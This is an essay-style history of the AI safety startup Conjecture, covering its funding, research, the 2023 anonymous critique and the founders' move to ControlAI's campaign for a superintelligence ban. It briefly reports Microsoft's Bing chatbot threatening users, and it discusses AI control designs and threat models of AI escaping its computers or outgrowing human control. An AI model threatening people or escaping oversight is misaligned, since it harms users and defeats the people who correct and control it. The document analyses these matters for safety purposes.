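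It is unclear what happened to Bankman-Fried's stake in Conjecture, and there appears to be no public record of a sale or of a claim by FTX's creditors. The estate had much more reason to pursue his larger AI investment, the almost $500 million that Alameda had put into Anthropic. Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic* reported that the estate sold two-thirds of that holding for $880 million. At that price the whole holding was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Alameda had paid. If the estate ended up with shares in Conjecture, it may have kept them, sold them privately or written them off. The company's closure in 2026 has probably left them worth little.

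### Why funders declined

No funder appears to have publicly explained why it turned Conjecture down, so the possible reasons come from Conjecture, its critics and the pattern of grants.

The best-supported explanations are the size of the request and the team's short record. Every grant in the table is below half a million dollars and pays for a defined programme, which fits Leahy's account of what such funds were willing to support. The critics' remark that Conjecture got much less than it asked for also fits. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic shows that far larger sums were available for a company with a safety mission, but that money came from his trading firm.

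The timing makes it harder to judge how much research quality influenced funders. The critics put it first among their objections, and Conjecture's leadership agreed in their reply that the research output had been weak. But in August 2022 the company had launched only four months earlier, so regrantors had little finished work to assess and must have relied mostly on the founders' records and plans. Research quality would have mattered more to anyone who considered funding Conjecture in 2023.

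Leahy said Conjecture's for-profit status was a concern before the launch. It did not rule out philanthropic funding, since Open Philanthropy paid the company four times and the Future Fund could invest in companies. A funder might still have objected that a grant for a company's research partly benefits its shareholders. The critics objected more to who controlled Conjecture, and wanted stronger outside governance before it received any more effective altruist money.

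Distrust probably affected some funding decisions, but it is impossible to say how many. The critics reported that funders had complained about how Leahy presented the company, but they could not give details because their sources had asked for confidentiality. Conjecture's leadership believed that prominent people in Bay Area AI safety had formed a poor opinion of the company from those same August conversations. They also suspected that people doubted their character because they had attacked effective altruists' support for OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics replied that many effective altruists shared those views and that the views had played no part in the review. Open Philanthropy trusted Conjecture enough to fund it and let it host students, whatever it thought of the founders.

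High estimates of the chance of catastrophe were probably the least important objection. The regrantors could have read Leahy's "I expect to die" interview, which appeared a few weeks before the August discussions, but the staff survey did not come out until May 2023. People who were paying to train alignment researchers already took the danger seriously. The closest critics came to this objection was to worry that Leahy's approaches to politicians and journalists were alarmist and might make the whole subject less credible.

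## The plan to pay for research with products, and what came of it

The recorded grants paid only for training programmes, so Conjecture's own research depended on investors and eventually on customers. Leahy planned to sell software that ran on the company's own models and spend the income on alignment research, which relied on several assumptions.

| Part of the plan | What it took for granted |
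|---|---|
| Train language models in-house | A small company could stay close to the best models, and the founders' experience at EleutherAI would keep the work manageable |
| Have a separate team sell software that runs on them | Good products would be easy to find, and building them would not take researchers away from alignment |
| Spend the income on alignment research | Sales would more than cover the cost of the models and the product team |
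| Avoid advancing the state of the art | Customers would pay for products built on models that were good but not the best |

Leahy was especially confident about the products, writing in the thread adamShimi opened that economic opportunities were "falling from the sky like candy", so researchers would not have to look for something to sell. He also expected good research to have useful by-products. The company had not chosen a product when it launched. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the founders listed paid access to models, interpretability tools and complete applications as possibilities, and said they would ask many alignment researchers about a product's risks before releasing it.

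### Research in the first eight months

Conjecture had three founders and five employees in March 2022. Its engineers built software for running large language models and examining their internal workings, while the researchers split into several groups.

The interpretability team worked on a basic obstacle to understanding these models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this makes it hard to say what the neuron does. In September 2022 the team proposed studying regions called polytopes instead of neurons. In many networks, each unit is roughly either on or off, and while the same units stay on, the network acts as one linear function. Each combination of on and off units therefore defines a region with flat sides, which is the polytope. The team found less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons.

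Two people who shared the pseudonym janus worked on theory. In an essay on "simulators", also from September 2022, they argued that a model trained only to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with its own goals. It continues a text as some plausible writer would, so it can produce many different characters depending on how the text begins. If janus were right, it would often be a mistake to ask what goals the model has, and better to ask which characters it can produce and what brings them out.

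Shimi ran Refine, an incubator whose five participants were supposed to come up with alignment research agendas radically different from existing ones. Instead, they mostly came away with a better understanding of the field. In Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine*, he partly blamed the selection process. He needed people who wanted to start on alignment at once, could cope with the strain of independent work, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most did well on these counts, but each fell short on at least one. The company did not plan another cohort.

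In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture's founders and a colleague, Chris Scammell, judged all this work harshly. They wrote that most of it had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They thought polytopes had negligible practical use so far. The essay on simulators was popular, but it had taken months, and experienced researchers had not found it helpful. Nobody else had publicly adopted Conjecture's policy on infohazards (information that is dangerous to spread). The founders were comparing their progress with what they thought humanity needed within a few years, a much higher standard than most eight-month-old research groups set themselves.

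The founders were just as critical of how they had raised money. They had given priority to the established alignment funders, which took far more of the senior staff's time than they expected. They had also spent a few months making their research easier for funders to follow, which slowed the research. Conjecture concluded that it should have started on products earlier and put more effort into raising venture capital. Leahy had chosen investors partly to avoid the hurdles of grant funding, but the company spent much of its first year dealing with those hurdles.

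Conjecture's product team was just forming when the review came out on 23 November 2022. The company planned to give its products a separate brand, Lemma Labs, build many demonstrations quickly and see which ones outside testers liked. A week later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon attracted far more companies to the same market.

The founders still believed that alignment needed many different approaches, but limited funds had already led them to concentrate on a single agenda.

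### Cognitive emulation

That agenda became cognitive emulation. Leahy wrote in *2 Years* (2024) that the first ideas dated from the late summer of 2022 and that the company needed another year or more to be sure of them. Conjecture presented the proposal publicly on 25 February in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), as a way to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs".

Leahy described alignment as building systems that want what people want, and wrote that nobody had solved it. Cognitive emulation was an attempt at the smaller problem of control, which is building systems that do exactly what people tell them and nothing else.

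An insurer could give each travel claim to a large language model and accept the verdict without knowing how the model reached it. A cognitive emulation system would instead follow the steps of a human claims handler. It would find the date and amount of the loss, check whether the policy covered that date, compare the amount with the limit, and write down a reason. A small language model might read the documents, but ordinary code would do the comparisons. Staff could read each step, correct a wrong one, and stop the process when a case looked odd.

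In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture explained why it thought this approach was safer. Developers could handle harder tasks by adding readable parts instead of building ever larger models. They would avoid autonomous agents and keep a person involved. They would not train one opaque system to do a whole job, since nobody can be sure what goals such training produces. If they knew what every part could do, they would know roughly what the whole could do. People could still misuse the system, but Conjecture hoped this risk would replace the danger of a system with the wrong goals.

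Customers might also pay for these properties. Leahy argued that businesses wanted software that carried out instructions reliably, and claimed that a cognitive emulation system that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times without fault. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. A company that solved this problem could sell its software to banks, insurers and government departments, and the same research would make AI easier to control. Conjecture would no longer have needed a product business separate from its research.

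There is no published test of Leahy's claim, and the company kept much of the technical detail private because of its infohazard policy. Conjecture later acknowledged a weakness in the design. The parts that read and write text are still language models, and developers who start from an existing model cannot know everything it has learned. Splitting a task into readable steps limits what each model is asked to do, but it does not explain what happens inside the model. The design also carried a commercial risk, because fewer customers would pay for the extra structure if further training made ordinary models reliable enough.

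### Departures and the end of the interpretability work

The two theorists behind janus left in late 2022, around the time the company was settling on the new agenda. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on polytopes, was among the interpretability researchers who left after the change.

Sharkey was also the lead author of a December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The team tested the method on artificial data whose features it already knew, and the method recovered them. Other laboratories widely adopted sparse autoencoders over the next two years, which probably makes this Conjecture's most influential technical result. Weeks before the report, the founders had written that the interpretability team had learned more in its last two months than in its first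 six. So the company gave up this work just as it was starting to go well, although the results offered no obvious product.

Conjecture also published less. Its *Latest Articles* has 20 posts from 8 November 2022 to 25 February 2023, but only eight from the following twelve months. Two of the eight report technical experiments, one of them by a student on a training programme with an outside mentor, and two others are about government policy. Some of the decline was probably deliberate, since the company kept its work on cognitive emulation largely private.

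### Verbalize

Conjecture released Verbalize, its first product, in early 2023. It was a subscription service that turned speech into text.

Verbalize was a poor test of the original plan. Transcribing speech differs from predicting text, so the product made little obvious use of the large language models that the plan depended on, and it did not seem to use the company's alignment research either. OpenAI had released a capable transcription model, Whisper, for free in September 2022, and the 2023 critics thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper. Several established companies, such as Otter.ai, already sold similar services. The critics did not think Verbalize had succeeded commercially by then, though it had been out for only a few months.

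There is no sign that it succeeded later. Leahy did not mention it in his review of the company's first two years, and the company's next customers were businesses.

### New plans in 2024

By February 2024 the company had about 20 people, and Leahy said it was "all in" on cognitive emulation. He described interpretability and simulators as part of an earlier exploration that had ended in many months of dead ends. He said the company had built state-of-the-art language models, was already working with its first enterprise customers, and wanted a few more partners who needed very reliable AI. He did not name the customers or say whether they were paying for a finished product, a trial or custom work.

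Ten months later the company had a new plan. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argued that developers should treat AI as software that they can design, test and maintain. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs for tasks that people could explain to an intern in written instructions but could not yet express in ordinary code.

Conjecture's roadmap had five overlapping phases. The company would start with Tactics, a platform where developers could put a small AI program online with a single line of code. Its own programming language, CTAC, would then make these programs easier to control, for instance by pausing one whose recent steps looked wrong until a person had checked them. The next phase would combine many small programs into large systems that were still manageable. After that, Conjecture wanted to teach models new facts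 and skills one at a time and check the effects of each. Cognitive emulation, the company's whole focus in February, was now the final phase.

One of Leahy and Alfour's examples is Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them for harder tasks. People can read the programs to see what the system has learned to do. Some early programs each did one clear job, but later ones overlapped and had names such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A library like this can become too messy to follow even if every program in it is readable. Leahy and Alfour hoped to prevent this with better tools, many of which did not exist yet.

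The roadmap also reversed part of the original business plan. Tactics let its users switch between model providers, so Conjecture was now selling tools for other companies' models. This saved it the cost of keeping up with those companies, but some of what customers spent would go to the laboratories whose race Leahy feared. Conjecture still wanted to train a model of its own that would learn patterns of language without facts, so that developers could add the facts later under supervision. Leahy and Alfour wrote that training it was too expensive and invited readers to fund it.

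Conjecture opened the roadmap by warning that humanity was unlikely to survive AI that could replace it, and ended by inviting developers to try Tactics, then in early testing. It also compared the AI industry's growth to a tumour, joking that this sounded like a great venture capital investment. Later that month, Conjecture published tutorials on building simple games with Tactics. These were still the latest posts on its website in April 2025.

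### Revenue, losses and staff

Conjecture's revenue does not appear to be public for any year. According to Endole, the company filed its 2024 accounts in a category for firms small enough to be exempt from audit. British law also lets small companies leave their profit and loss account off the public register, so the accounts need not include revenue.

The London company's balance sheet shows that its debts exceeded its assets by about £12.2 million at the end of 2023. If almost all the investors' money had reached it as debt, as seems likely, it had lost roughly that much since its incorporation in March 2022, or about £550,000 a month after counting any income from customers.

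Conjecture's cash fell by an average of £400,000 a month during 2024. If none of this went to repaying debt, the company would have needed that much more income each month to keep its cash from falling. A subscription service priced at £10 a month, for example, would have needed 40,000 more customers, even if serving them cost nothing.

The staff stopped growing at about the same time. The accounts list 25 employees for 2023, and Leahy counted 20 in February 2024. The cash left at the end of 2024 would have lasted until March 2026 only if the company had cut its monthly spending to about £200,000, half the 2024 rate. No later funding round is known.

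### The company in 2026

In January 2026 Leahy was still Conjecture's chief executive and, according to Endole, its only director. In March he announced that the company was winding down and that he was leaving for ControlAI. It is unclear whether anyone replaced him as chief executive. A British company must always have at least one director, so either he kept that role or someone else took it on.

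A company can stop work and lay off its staff months before it leaves the register. Conjecture's accounts for 2025, due by 30 September 2026, would show how much money it had left shortly before the announcement. It is unclear whether Conjecture filed them or still legally existed in October.

### Where the cycle broke

The weakest part of the plan was the connection between the models and the products. Conjecture trained language models, by Leahy's account, and carried out research, but neither of the products it released to the public seems to have needed a model that only Conjecture had. Verbalize competed with free software, and Tactics worked with models from other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, at least four times what Conjecture seems to have raised by the end of 2023. Conjecture therefore had no realistic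 way to stay close to the best models for long, and customers had little reason to pay for access to worse ones.

The late start probably made less difference. If the product team had begun in the spring of 2022, it would have had more time before ChatGPT appeared but faced the same problem within a year. Cognitive emulation was a better commercial idea because it offered reliability instead of raw ability and did not require the best model. But it was still research, and the company needed money to finish it before it could earn much from it. Even if its business customers paid well in 2024, their payments almost certainly did not cover its costs.

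## The 2023 criticism of the company and its reply

In June 2023, a few months after Verbalize came out, two anonymous critics writing as Omega posted a review of Conjecture on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They predicted that the company's products would run into trouble and that it would then turn to training larger language models.

The two critics said that one of them was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and that the other, who did most of the writing, had no technical background but knew the effective altruism community. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing would hurt them professionally, and they told readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Conjecture was the second organisation they reviewed, after Redwood Research, in a series on AI safety organisations with more than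 $10 million a year in funding. They planned to review Anthropic next. They argued that newcomers choose employers by prominence, which depends largely on money and press coverage, while experienced people share their doubts in private.

The critics used published research, interviews, news articles, private conversations and their own impressions. They sent a draft to a small group of experienced alignment researchers and another to Conjecture, and published the company's full reply below the review. They kept revising the review after publication and listed the changes. They first advised people not to work at Conjecture, but within days softened this to a recommendation to prefer most other AI safety organisations.

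### The case against the funding model

The critics thought Conjecture had achieved too little for the roughly $10 million it had received. They judged that all its public results together would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper. In their view, the researchers left their assumptions unclear, picked favourable evidence and rarely tested an observation in a second setting. The critics rated Redwood's work well above Conjecture's, although Redwood had a similar budget and team size and had also hired mostly people new to machine-learning research.

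In July 2023 the critics added that, at a generous $300,000 per employee per year, $10 million would pay for 33 years of one person's work, which they considered more than enough to try out a variety of approaches. Conjecture had probably put in less work than that. Its headcount grew from eight in March 2022 to about 22 by the time of the review, which suggests about 19 person-years for the whole company, including the product team. Conjecture had probably also spent more per person than the calculation assumed. The London company's balance sheet implies average losses of about £550,000 a month up to the end of 2023, or roughly $10 million by June. The cost of training and running models may explain much of the difference.

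The critics also thought the company had hired too early. Start-ups usually stay small until they find something customers want, and the critics thought a research group should stay small until it finds a promising direction. Managers of a large team have less time for research, and staff may defend the projects they were hired to work on. It is also harder to tell whether alignment research is going well than whether a product is selling, so a research group can keep growing for a long time while pursuing the wrong direction. The critics advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff, keep its product and policy teams small, and consider shrinking.

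Growth on this scale depended on investors, and the critics believed that many of them had little interest in alignment. Omega gave the example of Friedman, who had publicly expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly favoured open-source software, while Conjecture kept much of its research secret. The critics thought investors in general would care mainly about profit, so Conjecture would have to show a route to profit whenever it needed more money. They did not think Conjecture's investors were unusually bad.

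The critics then described how this pressure could lead the company to build stronger models. If Conjecture found a product that sold, a competitor could copy it and run the copy on a better model, perhaps one rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to choose between training an equally good model, which would add to the race, and renting one, which would mean paying part of its income to the companies it feared. The critics thought it likely that Conjecture would eventually "hit a wall" with its products and start scaling language models, which means training them with more data and computing power. They also expected any successful product to attract more investment to the whole field. They considered the danger much smaller than the one from Anthropic, which was growing faster and had sold more.

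The critics cited EleutherAI as a precedent. CoreWeave had given EleutherAI's volunteers computing power and then used their models to sell a paid service called GooseAI. The critics guessed that EleutherAI had produced so little safety research partly because it wanted to please such sponsors. The small amount of safety research is weak evidence for this, because volunteers who had set out to build open models would have spent most of their time doing that anyway.

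### The proposal to hand over the votes

The critics saw no outside check on Conjecture's founders, who held most of the votes. The secrecy policy had no legal force, so Leahy or a majority of the owners could cancel it at any time. Leahy was also the only person with access to every project, so employees might not know enough to object if the company began to increase the danger from AI.

The critics suggested "springing governance", a rule that would transfer voting power to an outside board when a specified event occurred. The event could be a sign that AGI was close, or total investment in the company passing a certain sum. Omega later suggested a valuation threshold instead.

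Suppose the threshold were a valuation of $100 million, and the founders owned two thirds of the company. Once an investor bought shares at that valuation, the outside board would start casting the votes on the founders' shares. The founders would still own the shares and would receive $200 million if somebody later bought the company for $300 million. But the board could block a sale or replace directors who insisted on training a dangerous model. The founders would control the company while it was small, but not once their decisions could affect many people.

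Each of the suggested events has a weakness. A valuation is easy to check, but founders can avoid crossing the threshold by not selling shares at that price. People disagree about what would count as a sign that AGI is close, and Conjecture's staff already thought it was only years away. Under the critics' plan, Conjecture would also have chosen the board, so the founders could have picked people who agreed with them.

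The critics wanted effective altruist funders to give Conjecture more money only if it made a change of this kind. This gave the company a reason to accept, but if the founders refused, they would have to rely mainly on commercial investors, and the pressure that worried the critics would grow.

Omega used OpenAI as a better example, because its commercial arm limited investors' returns and a nonprofit controlled it. One reader found this comparison absurd, because OpenAI might turn out to be the most destructive organisation ever. Omega replied that it was also worried about OpenAI and Anthropic, but more worried about Conjecture, which lacked even their safeguards. Five months later, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A board with full legal power may still be unable to use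 it if the company can't survive without its staff and its investors' money.

Conjecture did not respond to the proposal in its reply. It filed new articles in January 2024, but it is unclear what they changed. Leahy was still the only director two years later, so outsiders had probably not taken control.

### What investors heard

The critics also accused Conjecture of telling different funders different things. Omega wrote that, according to multiple sources, the company had presented itself as much more focused on products to venture investors than to effective altruists. Some of these sources had spoken to investors, and others to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. An experienced researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, although it worked mainly on safety. The critics gave no names or documents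 because their sources had asked for confidentiality, but acknowledged that this made it difficult for Conjecture to defend itself.

When readers questioned the accusation, Omega narrowed it to the claim that Leahy's pitch had given investors the impression that products were the company's main focus. Omega did not claim that he had hidden his alignment plans or his fear of extinction from them, which would have been nearly impossible given how openly he discussed both. It also accepted that he might have been more open with some investors than with others.

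This is plausible but hard to judge. A company that plans to do both research and products can honestly emphasise products to an investor and research to a grantmaker. Investors are misled only if they come away with the wrong idea of which the company will put first. Anyone who invested after the launch could have read Leahy's explanation that products were a way to pay for research. The backers he named in the launch announcement had committed earlier, so they had to rely on his older interviews and whatever he told them in private.

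### Conjecture's reply

In a joint letter, Conjecture's senior executives called the review "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it contained inaccuracies, criticised plans the company had dropped, and described private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They also thought it unfair to Leahy because it treated mistakes he had publicly admitted as signs of bad character.

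The executives' main complaint was that the review drew mostly on the confidential discussions with regrantors in August 2022. If so, someone had broken the confidentiality agreement, either by leaking the discussions or by taking part in them and then helping to write the review. The executives found it sad that being so open with the regrantors had given the company a reputation for being closed.

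Conjecture conceded that its research had been weak and pointed out that it had already written this publicly. It also said its strategy was open to debate and had changed before. It offered to debate anyone in public, explaining that it had sometimes turned down private debates because it wanted its views on the record. It also offered to help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation to answer about its plans, and asked the critics to rewrite their review as a set of questions and answers.

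The executives also argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to and always had, not "because the market and investors are demanding it". They cited OpenAI's and DeepMind's stated aim of building AGI and a pitch deck in which Anthropic planned a model orders of magnitude larger than its competitors'. In the deck, Anthropic also predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. The executives added that no leader of the three companies had signed the open letter calling for a pause. They argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race between AI companies should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

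If the executives were right, the founders' aims matter more than where the money comes from, and founders who fear superintelligence can take investors' money fairly safely. But Anthropic's pitch deck is awkward evidence for this, because companies write pitch decks to persuade investors. Anthropic evidently expected that promising a much larger model would help it raise money. Its founders may well have wanted to build the model anyway, but they could not have paid for it without investors. The executives also did not explain what Conjecture would do if its products failed and its investors wanted to see progress.

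The critics denied that the August discussions were their main source. They made the tone more neutral and gave Leahy clearer credit for admitting a mistake, but stood by their main claims. They agreed with some of what the executives said about the larger companies, but did not think this excused Conjecture. They declined the public debate because they lacked the time. In Omega's later reflections, the main writer was sad that Conjecture had not engaged more, and thought the review was both too short and too long.

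### The dispute over the investors and the research

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the investors. He had no stake in Conjecture and shared some of the criticisms, especially of its leadership style and its work on cognitive emulation. But he asked how the critics knew that the investors did not care about safety, and whether the critics had spoken to any of them. He had not spoken to the investors himself, but he had asked current or former employees and understood from them that Conjecture had managed to choose investors who took catastrophic risks seriously.

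Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, found this unconvincing. He thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profit unless there is evidence otherwise. If the employees and the critics' sources disagreed, he thought one side was probably wrong, but he saw no strong reason to think it was the critics.

Hobbhahn answered that angel investors often have motives besides profit. He knew of some investors Conjecture had not named publicly, and thought the ones he knew about were fairly sympathetic to safety by the standards of venture capital. Staff had also told him that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of extinction. But he accepted that his sources and the critics' contradicted each other and that he could not say who was right. Shah then called both his position and the critics' reasonable.

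Both accounts were second-hand, and no investor joined the discussion. The announced backers were all individuals, which supports Hobbhahn's point about angels. But the argument also applies to later investors, because a company that spends more than it earns has to find new ones, and they might have less sympathy for its mission.

Shah and Hobbhahn also disagreed about how to judge the research. Hobbhahn described Conjecture's approach as "hits-based", meaning that a team tries many uncertain ideas, hoping that a few will be very valuable. He thought such a team should be judged by how it responds to early results that are mostly failures, rather than criticised for them. Conjecture had responded by moving to research sprints of about two weeks. Shah asked how funders should choose between teams if anybody could excuse poor results by calling the work hits-based. He wanted specific reasons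 to expect a hit from this team. The critics did not object to the approach, but thought $10 million and 20 people were too much to bet on it without results.

Hobbhahn's reasons were that only about eight people had contributed to the public research, and that Conjecture's early work on sparse autoencoders, which about three people did in two weeks, had led several independent researchers he knew to change direction. The critics treated this as new information in the company's favour. They had based their criticism on the simulators essay, the polytopes work and the secrecy policy, and mentioned the autoencoders only in passing. Sparse autoencoders later succeeded at other laboratories, which suggests that Hobbhahn was right about their value, though Conjecture had dropped them by then.

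### The objection to anonymous critics

Another anonymous author, who denied working for or funding Conjecture, Redwood or Anthropic, objected to the whole series. The author wanted Omega to reveal its writers' funding, employers and conflicts of interest immediately, arguing that people have a right to face their accusers and that anyone could use anonymous reviews to damage a competitor. For writers with good reason to stay anonymous, the author suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could check their credentials and interests in private.

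A reader pointed out that the objector had apparently set up a new account just to make this complaint. If people were afraid to use their own names even to criticise anonymous critics, Omega's fear of being identified was probably reasonable. The objector replied that anonymity was fine as long as somebody could verify the author, and offered to be verified.

The objection has some force because the critics named organisations they thought better to work for than Conjecture, including Redwood, FAR and the alignment teams at large companies. These organisations compete for the same few candidates, and some for the same donors. An author who worked for one of them would have something to gain from the criticism, and readers could not check whether any did.

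But anonymity weakens some of the claims more than others. Readers could check the research for themselves, and Leahy had already written that the founders controlled the votes and the board. Readers could also judge the argument about products by its reasoning, whoever wrote it. For the claim about different pitches, however, they had to trust unnamed authors who relied on unnamed sources. One otherwise sympathetic reader complained that the two sides contradicted each other and that he could not tell who was right.

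Shah argued that advice against working somewhere should not need more evidence than advice in favour. He thought negative reviews already faced enough obstacles, since an employer has every reason to recommend itself and to correct mistakes in a critical review, while few people gain by writing one. Hobbhahn changed his mind on this and accepted that the critics' warning was appropriate, though he would have worded it more cautiously.

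### The forecasts in 2026

The critics made several predictions that later events can test, at least roughly.

| What the critics expected | What is known by October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to find a route to profit | Conjecture had turned to business customers by February 2024 and released a platform for developers that December | Right |
| Trouble with products | Neither Verbalize nor the platform is known to have succeeded, and the company began winding down in 2026 | Probably right |
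| Major changes of direction within a few years | The company's work was "all in" on cognitive emulation in February 2024 and had become a broader plan for cognitive software by December | Right |
| A choice between training top models and relying on competitors' models | The platform ran on other companies' models | Right |
| A turn to scaling language models that would add to the race | Conjecture lacked the money to train even the special model it wanted | Apparently wrong |
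| Secrecy might not last under commercial pressure | It is unclear whether the policy stayed in force | Unclear |

Young companies often change direction, so the critics deserve little credit for predicting that Conjecture would. They deserve more for seeing that better models from other companies would undercut a small laboratory's products, and for describing both ways it could respond. Conjecture chose the second when it released Tactics.

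The most important forecast, about scaling, seems to have failed. The best evidence for the forecast is Leahy's statement in February 2024 that Conjecture had built state-of-the-art language models, but he did not say how large they were or what he was comparing them with. By the end of that year, the company's remaining cash was a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost to train.

This does not show that the investors were harmless. Conjecture would have needed far more money to scale, and it apparently never raised it. The critics had described what a company might do under pressure from investors who were willing to keep funding it. Conjecture's products gave new investors little reason to invest, so the founders may never have had to choose whether to give in to such pressure.

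There is some evidence that the founders would have resisted anyway. They asked readers to fund only one model, which was to learn language without facts, and they presented it as an alternative to the large general models other companies were building. Leahy eventually wound the company down and went to campaign against superintelligence, much as the executives had advised their critics to do in 2023.

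## From research company to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence

Leahy was campaigning long before Conjecture ran short of money. In February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was threatening some of its users, he told TIME that developers were only putting "a nice little mask" on systems that remained alien underneath. He signed the letter calling for a pause the following month, and on 2 May he warned about "god-like AI" on CNN. In June, Omega published the review *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which linked to eight interviews Leahy had given to journalists and expressed concern that his approaches to policymakers were alarmist.

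The company also employed people to work on policy. Andrea Miotti was its head of strategy and governance, so investors probably paid for some of this early campaigning through his salary and Leahy's.

The British government invited Leahy to the first AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Less than two weeks beforehand, he told the *Guardian* that he expected the summit to avoid the main danger, AI that surpasses people. If nobody could control such systems, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us". He wanted governments to pause AGI development, although Conjecture had described itself on its website as an AGI company eighteen months earlier.

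### How ControlAI began

By the time of the summit, Leahy was working with ControlAI, a new campaign group. Miotti had registered it in Britain on 22 August 2023 as Secure Future Research Ltd. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as founder and chief executive, and the group has also credited Alfour with helping him set it up. Adam Shimi, who had run Conjecture's Refine incubator, later joined as a policy researcher.

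Leahy's role is less clear. He campaigned with ControlAI in its first months and advised it before joining its staff, but ControlAI does not call him a founder. The British company register lists only Miotti and Eva Behrens, another original director, as people with significant control. ControlAI was therefore legally separate from Conjecture from the start, although the two shared people and opinions.

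At first the group campaigned for more than a ban on superintelligence. Early in 2024 it campaigned against deepfakes (fake images and recordings of real people), and TIME interviewed Leahy under the headline "Researcher: To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes". Deepfakes are a much smaller danger than extinction, but governments were more likely to act on them soon.

### The papers of 2024

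In the autumn of 2024, people from the two organisations published two long papers within weeks of each other. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two other writers, set out a three-phase plan for governments. First, countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Next, they would set up international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing the ban. Finally, researchers would work out how to measure and predict what an AI system can do, so that people could build powerful AI and stay in control of it.

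The first phase of ControlAI's plan would also have banned AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computers it runs on, and "unbounded" AI, whose abilities nobody can work out in advance. The plan therefore did not depend only on recognising superintelligence. Leahy's company, Conjecture, was trying to make systems with predictable limits, and a ban on unbounded AI would have helped it to sell them. Conjecture's possible commercial interest in the proposal was small, though, since it had few customers at the time.

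Leahy, Alfour and Scammell of Conjecture wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti and Shimi. They argued that researchers are far from solving alignment and that the companies racing to build AGI will not stop voluntarily. They blamed the race largely on the beliefs of the people leading it, as Conjecture's executives had done in their reply to Omega. They wanted readers to learn about the subject and put pressure on their governments, and did not suggest that better research could solve the problem in time.

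That December, Leahy and Alfour were also inviting developers to try Conjecture's new platform. Promoting the platform is consistent with telling the public that governments must stop the AI race, as long as the platform is safer than what the race produces.

### What ControlAI asks for

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence that applies to companies, states and anyone else, but it does not support every proposal to slow AI down. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour rejected both a ban on new data centres in the United States and looser rules for AI companies. They objected that developers could still build dangerous AI even if the United States stopped building data centres.

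The group meets politicians one at a time, explains the risk of extinction and asks them to support a ban in public. In an account of its first year or so of this work, ControlAI (2026) argued that countries would accept the drawbacks of a ban only if their leaders understood the danger. It hopes that a few governments will first ban superintelligence at home and then agree a treaty modelled on those against nuclear weapons, with inspections and sanctions.

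This order of events answers the objection that a country which bans superintelligence alone only leaves others to build it. Miotti conceded in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) that a national law does not solve the international problem. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who advises ControlAI, made the same argument for a defence think tank in June 2026. He thought this shared interest might be the best basis for cooperation between states that agree on little else (Browne, 2026).

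A ban could fail because governments might agree about superintelligence but disagree about how close to it they can safely go. A country that expects to control its AI has a reason to keep developing it, and another country that distrusts the first has a reason to keep up. Inspectors would also need to recognise a dangerous system before it was finished, which is harder than finding enriched uranium.

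### What it had achieved by early 2026

ControlAI started its parliamentary campaign in late 2024. By January 2026, more than 110 British lawmakers had publicly recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security. This was about half of those the group had briefed. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff, compared with Conjecture's 25 in 2023. By March it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It had one employee each in Canada and Germany, and in two months they raised the number of lawmakers briefed there from about 50 to more than 100.

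These are the group's own figures, from a report that invites donors to get in touch. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favoured more funding for the group. It counted 125 British supporters after sixteen months and stressed that the group had started with no contacts in Parliament. The point about contacts may be a little generous, since Leahy had been talking to British policymakers in 2023. The two houses have roughly 1,400 members, so fewer than one in ten had signed. Signing also carries much less political risk than voting against the government.

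What the politicians did next is better evidence of influence. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a peer asking the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence in Britain and work for an international prohibition. These requests are close to ControlAI's programme. In *Thursday 29th January 2026*, another speaker named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition.

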